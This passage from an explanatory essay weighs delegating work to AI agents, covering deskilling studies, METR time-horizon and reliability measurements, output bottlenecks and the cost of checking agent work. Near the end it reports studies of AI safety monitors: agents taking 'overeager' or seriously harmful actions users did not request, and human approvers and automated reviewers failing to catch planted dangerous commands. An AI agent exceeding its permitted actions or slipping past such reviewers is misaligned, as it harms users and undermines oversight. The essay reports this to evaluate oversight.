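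A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
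| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before the AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that such an effect may disappear once the AI is gone. This is plausible, but the trial can't rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the results are compatible with a fall of about five points. They also gained nothing measurable from the AI, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The inexperienced doctors averaged almost a year and a half of extra practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss.

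If the Polish effect is real but temporary, it matters most to firms that divide similar cases between people and machines, because their staff keep switching between handling cases themselves and leaving them to the machines.

### Skills that people never acquire

A person who delegates from the beginning may never learn the skill. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on how the library works, reading code and finding errors. Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* gives the average scores as 50% for the group that had used AI and 67% for the group that had not.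 The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

Within the AI group, results varied with how people used the assistant. Those who delegated everything were the fastest, at 19.5 minutes, and scored 39%. Those who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Those who had the AI write code and then made sure they understood it took 24 minutes and scored 86%. Each subgroup had only a few people, and they chose their own approach, so stronger programmers may simply have asked better questions. Still, full delegation saved less than five minutes over approaches whose users scored much higher.

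Two other studies suggest the same. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was removed. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of the programming-contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those on the rosters of two elite competitions. People in both studies chose how much help to use, so weaker learners may have used more. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), current evidence does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments measure learning in small groups, while data on AI use covers many people but does not show what they learn.

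Some skills are also worth losing. Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their quiz, partly because they expect details such as function syntax to matter less as AI tools spread. They tested the abilities people need to supervise AI. Similarly, the owner can forget her account codes as long as she can still recognize a wrong price. To stay in practice, she could process ten ordinary invoices by hand each month, at a cost of $50 in time. Skill loss is then another cost in her sum, and it justifies a fixed limit only where regular practice can't preserve a skill people will need.

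### What a limit costs other people

The most serious objection to fixed limits is that they can also cause harm. A hospital might, for example, refuse to use AI in colonoscopies to protect its doctors' skills. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain came on top of the reduced Polish rate of 22.4%, doctors would find adenomas in 30.5% of patients with AI, compared with 28.4% before its introduction. Even after the skill loss, using AI for everyone would identify 21 more patients with adenomas per 1,000. A hospital that used AI for only some patients would still identify more than before if it used AI for more than about 74% of them.

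This calculation combines figures from different groups of patients, and the 8.1 points may be too high for experienced doctors in everyday practice, since the Norwegian doctors gained nothing from AI. If AI doesn't help experienced doctors find more adenomas, any loss of skill makes patients worse off. A rule against AI could therefore be right for one hospital and harmful at another.

A defender of limits can accept this and still refuse to let a machine make certain decisions, such as whether to fire on a person. The objection is harder to answer when a limit is based on risk, because the interests of the people who would have benefited from the agent also count. Limits of this kind should change as the evidence improves.

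A firm also risks losing business if it adopts a limit and its competitors don't, as Gwern argues. If the workshop reads every application while a rival lets an agent choose, only the workshop pays the extra $160. A law such as the AI Act would require both to maintain oversight, though it lets them decide how many applications a person reads.

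## How reliable agents are on long tasks, and what the saved time yields

Much of the disagreement about delegation concerns how often agents finish long tasks correctly and whether the hours they save produce anything customers pay for. Both can be measured, but researchers have measured reliability far more often.

### A hundred steps in a row

Suppose it takes 100 steps to book and prepare the workshop's stand at a trade fair, from choosing a plot to ordering the electricity. An agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the booking. The chance that all 100 steps go right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. If the agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time, an improvement the owner would hardly notice in a single step, the chance rises to 90%.

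An agent can also notice its mistakes and repair them. The table assumes that it still errs on one step in 100.

| Mistakes noticed and repaired | Lasting mistakes per 1,000 steps | Chance that all 100 steps end up right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 37% |
| Half | 5 | 61% |
| Nine in ten | 1 | 90% |
| 99 in 100 | 0.1 | 99% |

An agent that catches and fixes nine in ten of its mistakes is as reliable as one that makes a tenth as many. Catching them sooner also saves steps. An agent that checks only at the end, and starts again if something went wrong, needs 273 steps on average to get one correct booking. If it checks after every ten steps and repeats only the faulty ten, it needs about 111. The tests in the Bun translation served as such checks. An agent can't fix a mistake that it doesn't detect or can't reverse, such as paying a non-refundable deposit for the wrong week.

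Agents have become better at recovering from mistakes. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) read transcripts of failed runs by an early version of GPT-4 and a later model. The later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, while the earlier one tended to repeat the failed action. But agents still struggled when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information, as happens in much office work.

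Multiplying per-step accuracies also assumes that steps fail independently and that every mistake is fatal. But a typo in the company description wouldn't ruin a trade-fair booking. Researchers therefore can't calculate an agent's success on a long job from its accuracy on single steps, and have to measure it on whole tasks.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measurement of how reliably agents complete long tasks. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do a set of tasks as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the average time of their successful attempts. METR then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts success from task length. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.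 A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take a person two hours, and the agent usually needs much less time to do them.

The people METR hires know nothing about the project beforehand, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone familiar with the work might need far less time. The workshop owner renews the van's insurance in 45 minutes because she knows which drivers to list and where the old policy is. A stranger might need two hours, and the agent also starts without that knowledge.

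METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score most of the results. METR found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole instead. At OpenAI, where agents do real research, success between August and October 2026 also depended heavily on the kind of task. TechRadar gives estimated success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

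### The newest horizons

Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. In February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In May, it added Claude Mythos Preview but gave only a lower bound of 16 hours, warning that estimates above that were unreliable with its current tasks. METR's November update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America, and Faisal puts the newest horizon at about a work week.

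Measuring an agent's time horizon requires tasks it fails as well as tasks it solves. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, so METR had little data for setting an upper limit. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the suite contained few very long tasks, and that METR had more often guessed how long those take humans. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy", and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

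The human times add further uncertainty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons while allowing for failed human attempts and for differences between people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a five-hour horizon could be anything from about two hours to more than eleven. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more certain than any single value.

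Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty for AI, either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AIs without assuming that it does. They found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

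Even so, agents appear to be improving quickly. In January 2026, Cotra's median guess for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

### From half the time to nearly always

The owner would not hand over her payments to an agent that succeeds half the time. She wants to know how long a task it can do with 99% success, but METR does not publish that figure. Measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

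Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a way to estimate how an agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. He assumed that the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task. The 80% horizon is about 0.32 (ln 0.8 ÷ ln 0.5) times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is about one-seventieth of it.

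The measured 80% horizons are shorter than that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's original study, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough, given the noise. But the ratio was about 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.5 and at most 0.19 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anyone who needs 80% success from these agents has to give them much shorter tasks than the half-life would suggest.

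Ord has since withdrawn the model. His *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who added a second number, *k*, to the formula:

*chance of success = 0.5^((task length ÷ 50% horizon)ᵏ)*

If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant and the half-life model holds. Hamilton found values clustered around 0.6 for AI agents, which means that success falls off sooner on short tasks and more slowly on long ones. For an agent with a five-hour horizon, the two versions give very different answers:

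| Success wanted | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, *k* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 97 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |

On a ten-hour task, the second version gives a 35% chance of success instead of 25%. That helps someone who can make many attempts and keep the best result, but it is of little use to the owner, who mostly has short tasks and wants them done right.

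The 16-second figure is very uncertain. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord slightly prefers Hamilton's curve because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". He had also expected a lower *k* for Opus 4.5 than for other models, because its 80% horizon is unusually short, and was puzzled that the estimate was no lower.

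The choice of curve also affects how long the owner might have to wait. If horizons keep doubling every four months, agents' success rate on a five-hour job will rise from 50% today to 99% in about two years under a constant failure rate, or in almost three and a half years with *k* = 0.6. Holding *k* fixed seems reasonable because it has changed little from one model to the next, but a forecast this far outside the measured range could easily be wrong by a year or more.

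### Hard tasks or late failures

A failure rate that falls with task length can come from a mixture of easy and hard tasks, so it does not necessarily mean that an agent that got through the first hour is unlikely to fail in the second.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. It completes 50% of one-hour tasks. It completes 81% of easy two-hour tasks and 1% of hard ones, which is 41% overall, above the 25% that a half-life of one hour predicts. It completes 63% of half-hour tasks, below the predicted 71%. So the average success rate behaves as if failures became rarer over time, although the failure rate within each task is constant.

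In METR's tests, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a typical horizon curve is equally consistent with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or rises during each task. Zhao distinguishes these cases by running the same task twice. If the failure rate is constant, an agent succeeds on both runs of a one-hour task exactly as often as it completes a two-hour task once, which is 41% of the time in Zhao's example. If the agent succeeds on both runs more often than it completes a task twice as long, the failure rate must rise during the task.

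Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs. No model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. All five leading models in METR's older data showed a rising rate, even when Zhao compared only runs from separate batches, which are less likely to share a technical fault. In the newer data, three of the five leading models that allowed this comparison showed a rising rate. But when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, none of the ten leading models did. Zhao is the preprint's only author, relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics, and reports having checked it personally. A rising rate might also just mean that longer tasks are harder for agents than their human times suggest.

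How to delegate depends on the cause. If problems build up as an agent works, the owner should split a long job into pieces and have each one checked before the next begins. If some tasks are beyond the agent, splitting them may achieve little, and the owner would do better to identify those tasks and keep them herself.

### The same task five times

Sorting tasks this way works only if an agent succeeds and fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose two agents each get 90% of the 150 monthly invoices right. The first always fails on the 15 from one supplier, so the owner files those herself in an hour. The second fails on a different 15 each month, so she has to check all 150 to find them, which takes two and a half hours, not including corrections.

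Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested this kind of consistency. They gave 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, two sets of tasks: 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing, files and reasoning, and 26 simulated customer-service cases at an airline. Each model attempted every task five times. The researchers scored the consistency of the outcomes as

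*consistency = average of (2 × success rate on the task − 1)²*

A task that the model solves five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that it never solves. A task that it solves four times out of five scores only 0.36. The measure thus leaves out how capable the agent is. (An agent that always fails is perfectly consistent.)

Every model had low consistency in its outcomes when it repeated the same task. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because a large model has more ways to approach a problem. The models tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Their computing use also varied widely, especially on the assistant tasks, so the cost of a job was hard to predict.

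The researchers also combined consistency with robustness and predictability in an overall reliability score. Over the two years of releases, the score improved moderately on the airline cases and barely on the assistant tasks, while accuracy rose much faster.

The models did better on some parts of reliability than on reliability overall. They coped well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, though many still had trouble when the same instruction was worded differently. The newest models also estimated their overall success rates more accurately. But on the assistant tasks, they had not become noticeably better at giving lower confidence to their wrong answers than to their right ones. If an agent is 90% sure of every invoice and right about 90% of them, its confidence doesn't help anyone find the 10% it got wrong.

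The newest models broke rules much less often in the airline cases. When models broke a rule, the most common problem was an incorrect charge or refund, which is a concern for anyone who wants an agent to make payments.

Some of these results may not carry over to other settings. The airline test has only 26 tasks because the researchers dropped 24 that contained errors. In each test, they tried only one way of connecting the models to their tools. The overall score also depends on how the researchers weighted its parts.

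METR's data suggest more consistency. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian, who found that all runs had the same result for 83% of model-task pairs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. But many of METR's tasks are very easy or far too hard for a given model, so agreement on those is unsurprising. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría, who found that the horizon at which an agent succeeds four times out of four is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. A 50% horizon of five hours would therefore become a little over two hours.

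Rabanser and colleagues conclude that the reliability an agent needs depends on its autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be useful to someone who reviews its work, but may be unacceptable when it runs alone.

### From finished tasks to finished products

Even a reliable agent saves time only on the tasks it does. If the workshop's bench for fitting drawers is already busy all week, having an agent send quotes twice as fast will lengthen the queue of orders without producing more furniture, which is what the workshop earns its money from.

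In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) collected 240 real freelance projects in fields such as design, video and architecture, and asked people whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's finished work. In October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of the projects. That result is too old to describe the agents of late 2026, but it was far below agents' test scores at the time, and few benchmarks apply so strict a standard.

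The best evidence on output comes from programming. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers at a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. The developers produced 2.09 times as many pull requests. It is unclear how much of the increase was extra work, because developers can also meet such a target by splitting one change into two. As the title suggests, someone still had to review the additional code.

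In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with data on when each one used AI tools. They compared developers who took up a tool with similar developers who had not. Commits, the individual changes that developers save, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents.

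The gains were much smaller at later stages of software development. MIT Sloan reports 50% more projects and 30% more releases. Quartz, covering the same study, reported a 741% increase in lines of code and a 20% increase in releases. The exact figure for releases is therefore unclear, but both are a small fraction of the increase in code. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use did not increase.

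The researchers attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, half the value in the example of Growiec's model, so the human part limits output even more. If the two parts carry equal weight and the human part stays fixed, a 180% increase in the AI's part raises output by 24%, and even an unlimited increase would raise it by only 26%. Equal weights are an assumption, but the result is in the same range as the measured rise in releases. If this explanation is right, faster review, testing or product decisions would raise output much more than better coding agents alone, which would add almost nothing further.

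That may be too pessimistic. Programmers may need a year or two to reorganize their work around agents, and many write in-house software that never appears in an app marketplace. The comparison could also overstate the benefit of agents, since a developer may start using one just as a busy project begins. A matched comparison reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Twelve times the productivity, twice the progress

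AI companies have gone furthest in delegating their main work to agents, so they should show the largest gains. METR spent 11 weeks investigating AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, employees with access to the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Anthropic's models were improving on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast as they had before October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

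By Amdahl's law, both figures could be right. If work that originally took about 52% of the time became 12 times as fast with AI and the rest stayed the same, progress would reach 1.9 times its old rate. But the employees' figure comes from interviews and informal polls on Slack, the company's chat service, and the two figures have different baselines because staff were already using AI before October 2025.

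This is still the strongest sign that the work agents save can lead to final results. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress. Advocates of wide delegation can fairly say that gains are slower elsewhere because other firms have delegated so little of their work. But few firms have a main product that agents are so well suited to improve, or can measure improvement as quickly as by running a benchmark.

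A success rate can also include tasks that agents completed only with human help. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reported in September that more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI had needed someone to intervene. The company's November figure of 35% for tasks of that length counts only those that agents finished on their own. A firm that mistakes a rate that includes human help for one that excludes it will hire too few people to help.

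Across the economy, the effect on profit is harder to find. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms that reported any effect of AI on profit stayed at 37%. That share doesn't measure the size of the effect, which could have grown within those 37%. Many of the other firms may have gained something that their accounts don't separate from other changes that year.

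### Trials with and without AI

Self-reports deserve particular caution because of a trial that METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains* reports a 19% slowdown with AI. Afterwards, the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

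The tools have changed so much that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. METR's follow-up in early 2026 pointed towards a speed-up and probably understated the benefit. Many developers kept certain tasks out of the trial because they no longer wanted to do them without AI, and those were probably the tasks on which it helped most.

A trial could avoid this by randomly assigning whole teams, rather than single tasks, to work with or without agents for several months, so that nobody could withhold the most suitable work. It would count all human hours, including instructions, review and repair, and compare the work that customers accepted and were still using six months later. The bottleneck explanation would be right if teams with agents wrote twice as much code but delivered about the same amount, and the advocates would be right if those teams delivered twice as much after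 a few months of reorganizing. The trial would be expensive, and a firm that believes in agents may not want half its teams to work without them.

To study reliability, Zhao proposes giving agents the same task at several lengths, such as the first hour of a five-hour job and then the first two hours, and running each version several times. Researchers could also plant a mistake early on and see whether the agent repairs it or builds on it. These tests would help show whether an agent failed because it got into trouble along the way or because the task was too hard from the start.

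The owner could run a small trial by tossing a coin before each of her 400 yearly chores to decide whether to use the assistant. After a year, with about 200 done each way, she would know whether it saves her time. Measuring rare, expensive mistakes would take much longer. To be 95% confident that an unchecked payment agent stays below its break-even rate of one mistake in 2,900 payments, she would need to see about 8,700 payments in a row without a mistake. At 150 a month, that would take almost five years, and she would have replaced the agent with a newer one well before then. A company such as Tipalti, which handles payments for many firms, could presumably collect that many far sooner and publish the error rate.

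## Whether people can check an agent's work, and at what cost

In the workshop's sums, handing over payments was worthwhile only if the owner checked them, and the sums assumed that she catches 99 out of 100 mistakes. She can't afford to do much worse. The agent saves her 80 cents per payment after computing and checking, but its mistakes would cost an average of $40 per payment if nobody caught them. To break even, she has to catch 98% of them. (If she would misdirect one payment in 2,000 herself, 88% is enough.)

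The time she spends checking matters as much. She takes six minutes to make a payment and four to check one. If a check also took six minutes, she would save no time and still have to pay for the agent.

### Cheap to automate, expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare each task with two thresholds. A firm automates a task when the agent costs less than the wage of the person who would otherwise do it. The task is verifiable when checking the result costs less than safety is worth to the firm, an amount they call the verification budget. This sorts tasks into four zones, shown here with examples from the workshop:

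| | Checking costs less than the budget | Checking costs more than the budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent costs less than a person** | Safe industrial zone: matching an invoice with its order | Runaway risk zone: choosing a varnish for children's beds |
| **Agent costs more than a person** | Human artisan zone: hand-finishing a tabletop | Pure tacit zone: teaching an apprentice to judge timber |

Tasks in the runaway risk zone worry Catalini and colleagues most, because a firm saves money by automating them but can't afford to check the results. Suppose an agent picks the varnish from suppliers' documents, and a laboratory test costs $600. If the varnish has a 1% chance of being unsafe and would then cause $100,000 of harm, the test prevents an expected loss of $1,000 and is worth buying. But if the owner expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, the test is worth $250 to her, so she skips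 it. They therefore favor strict liability and compulsory insurance, which would make firms willing to pay for more checking.

But a task can fail the second test without being dangerous. Unchecked filing mistakes cost the workshop an average of 20 cents per invoice and a check costs 50 cents, so filing is also in the runaway risk zone, though it does little harm. The zone is alarming only for tasks whose mistakes are expensive, whether for the workshop or for someone else.

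The cost of checking in their model depends mainly on how long a mistake stays hidden:

*cost of checking = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience*

A compiler reports an error in milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to become apparent. The reviewer may need only an hour to read the investment proposal but remains responsible for the outcome during those years, and this responsibility is included as a cost in the model. Hiring a more experienced reviewer doesn't necessarily make checking cheaper. If someone with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much.

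Catalini and colleagues point out that the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. People can also check some results, such as mathematical proofs, without understanding how the AI produced them. But agents are taking on longer jobs, and the researchers expect the cost of computing to fall much faster than the cost of human attention, so that agents do more and more work that is too expensive for people to check. They add that automation may leave fewer people with the experience to check it. This is a theoretical prediction, and they don't measure how many tasks are already too expensive to check. They also describe ways to reduce the cost of checking, such as tamper-evident logs of what an agent did, but nobody knows how much these will help.

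According to the paper, experts will probably check samples where they can't check everything. For filing, a sample can reveal a rise in errors. If the error rate of the workshop's filing agent rose from 4% to 20%, a monthly sample of 15 invoices would contain three mistakes on average instead of fewer than one, and checking it would cost $7.50. But sampling doesn't protect payments, because if the owner checks one in ten, nine-tenths of the misdirected ones leave the account before she sees them.

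### When it pays not to look

The owner bears both the burden of checking and the loss from any mistake she misses, while an employee bears much less of that loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who chooses whether to hand a task to an AI and how hard to check the result. A worker who finds a mistake redoes the task by hand.

Workers differ in efficiency, β, which makes doing the task by hand less costly, and in checking skill, α. With checking effort *s*, between 0 and 1, a worker finds this share of the AI's mistakes:

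*share of mistakes found = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs)*

In the paper's default example, the worker gets 75% of tasks right and the AI gets 65% right. The worker gains 8 from a success and loses 6 from a failure, while the institution gains 14 and loses 12. Doing the task by hand costs the worker 5 × (1 − β), and checking costs *s*. The institution bears 30% of the worker's costs, for example because it has to pay more for harder work.

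Take a worker with β = 0.5. Working by hand gives the worker 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 2.5 = 2.0. Delegating without checking gives 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1, so the worker prefers it, although the institution's result falls from 6.75 to 4.9. What happens next depends on how good the worker is at checking:

| | By hand | Delegates, α below 0.18 | Delegates, α = 0.3 | Delegates, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
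| Checking effort | – | 0 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| AI mistakes found | – | 0% | 23% | 58% |
| Tasks done right | 75% | 65% | 71% | 80% |
| Worker's result | 2.00 | 3.10 | 3.25 | 4.03 |
| Institution's result | 6.75 | 4.90 | 6.25 | 8.48 |

The AI benefits both the worker and the institution when the worker is skilled at checking its work. A worker whose checking skill, α, is below about 0.18 doesn't check at all, because even the first bit of effort costs more than it brings in. The AI makes a mistake on 35% of tasks, and finding one is worth 8 to this worker after subtracting the cost of redoing the task. The first bit of effort finds mistakes at a rate of 2α, so it brings in 8 × 0.35 × 2α, or 5.6α, for each unit of cost, which is less than 1 if α is below 0.18. If α is between 0.18 and about 0.37, the worker checks, but the institution would still be better off without the AI.

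The workers in this model know exactly how good the AI is, but they skip the check because they do all the work of checking and bear only part of the loss from a mistake. One of the paper's remedies is to pay workers for the effort they put into checking. With a bonus of 0.2 per unit of effort, the worker with α = 0.3 checks harder and the institution's result rises from 6.25 to 6.56, even after it pays the bonus. This requires the institution to observe the effort, which a record of how many approvals someone clicked wouldn't show.

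### Better checkers, worse results

For the worker with β = 0.5, checking increases steeply but smoothly once α passes 0.18. A more efficient worker can change behavior abruptly. If β = 0.8, the worker gets 3.5 from working by hand, which is better than delegating without a check. With α = 0.35, this worker does everything by hand and the institution gets 7.2. With α = 0.36, the worker delegates everything and checks it with an effort of 0.76, and the institution gets 7.05. The slight improvement in checking skill leaves the institution slightly worse off, because the worker now checks well enough to want to delegate but not well enough for the institution to benefit.

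A more accurate AI can make the institution's results worse. Suppose the efficient worker is a poor checker, with α = 0.1. When the AI gets 65% of tasks right, this worker ignores it. When it gets 70% right, the worker delegates everything without checking, and the institution's result falls from 7.2 to 6.2. If the worker believes the AI has improved to 70% but it still gets only 65% right, the result falls to 4.9.

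These switches are sudden partly because the model is simple. Huang and colleagues show that if delegation gets more awkward as workers delegate more, some workers delegate only part of the work and the transition is smoother. They also chose the default numbers to make the effects visible. With β = 0.5, unchecked delegation harms the institution only if the AI gets less than about 72% of tasks right. An AI nearly as accurate as the worker wouldn't need checking, as long as its mistakes were no worse than the worker's.

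The researchers use a clinician's diagnoses of 38 chest X-ray cases to show how a firm could apply the model to its own records. Alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 17 cases. The AI did so in 14 cases, and the clinician with the AI's help did so in 15, in about a third less time. Using the model, the researchers estimate that the clinician found only 9% of the AI's mistakes and would have done better to work alone. But with so few cases, two more correct diagnoses with the AI's help would have removed the difference. The researchers present the example as an illustration and don't claim that it tests the model.

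### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic has published a much larger measurement of how well people check, as part of its case for making auto mode the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. Under the older setup, the agent asks the user for permission before running a command. In auto mode, a separate model reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

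The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated in a coding study, but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of one ordinary permission prompt. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no harm. The automated reviewer judged the same commands.

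| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Reviewer allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

The human testers stopped 143 commands, or 13.6%, and the automated reviewer stopped 937, or 89%. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands the reviewer missed, compared with 15% of those it stopped.

They also became less careful as the session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The reviewer's rate stayed the same.

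At these rates, asking a person about every action is an expensive way to catch the dangerous ones. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt takes five seconds. A person who catches 13.6% of dangerous actions has to read about 7,350 prompts for each one stopped. That takes just over ten hours and, at the owner's $30 an hour, costs $306.

The 13.6% may not apply to people's own work. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and people might read more carefully when a mistake would destroy a month of their work. On the other hand, the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and people would probably miss subtle ones more often. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the study can't show whether a few testers are reliably good at catching them. The decline over a session could also partly reflect differences between testers, since those who approve everything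 quickly reach the fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic sells the reviewer, so it had a commercial interest in the result.

Records of real use point in the same direction but are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm, and users weren't assigned to the two modes at random. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't measure how often either mode leads to harm overall.

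### What an AI reviewer misses

Willison points out that the automated reviewer would still have let 11% of the planted commands through. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports a somewhat worse earlier result from Anthropic's own benchmarks, where the reviewer missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than it should. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions.

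If that false-alarm rate is typical, an automated reviewer could make human checking much more useful. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the reviewer catches 89% of dangerous actions, nearly one alarm in five would be real, compared with one prompt in 1,000 if the owner checked every prompt herself. At a minute per alarm, finding a real danger would cost her less than $3. A trial could test whether people stay alert at that rate.

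Catalini and colleagues warn against relying on AI to check AI, because the two may have the same blind spots. Suppose an agent makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 tasks and a reviewer misses 10% of mistakes. If the reviewer is equally likely to miss any of them, about five remain. But if 20 of the 50 look right to both systems and the reviewer misses 10% of the other 30, then 23 remain. A test with planted commands can't detect this problem, because the agent didn't make those mistakes. The 17% figure comes from real actions, so it is probably the better guide to shared blind spots, although Anthropic has since changed the reviewer.

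Some checks don't need a model or a person's attention. A few lines of code can compare the account number on each payment with the one on file for that supplier. If this catches 90% of the agent's payment mistakes, the owner has to catch only 80% of the rest to reach the 98% she needs. That is still demanding, but she could concentrate on the cases that code can't check, such as whether the timber on the invoice arrived.

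### Plans and prompts

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of individual permission requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) gave the figure as 93% in March and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval.

The difference suggests that people review better when they can judge the purpose of the work and still have time to change it. A plan might read: "Pay the 34 invoices due this week, $21,400 in all, and hold the two whose prices differ from the order." The owner knows roughly what she owes and which suppliers she still uses, so she can spot a strange total. She has much less information for judging a request to run one command in the middle of the job, and she may have already seen 33 harmless requests.

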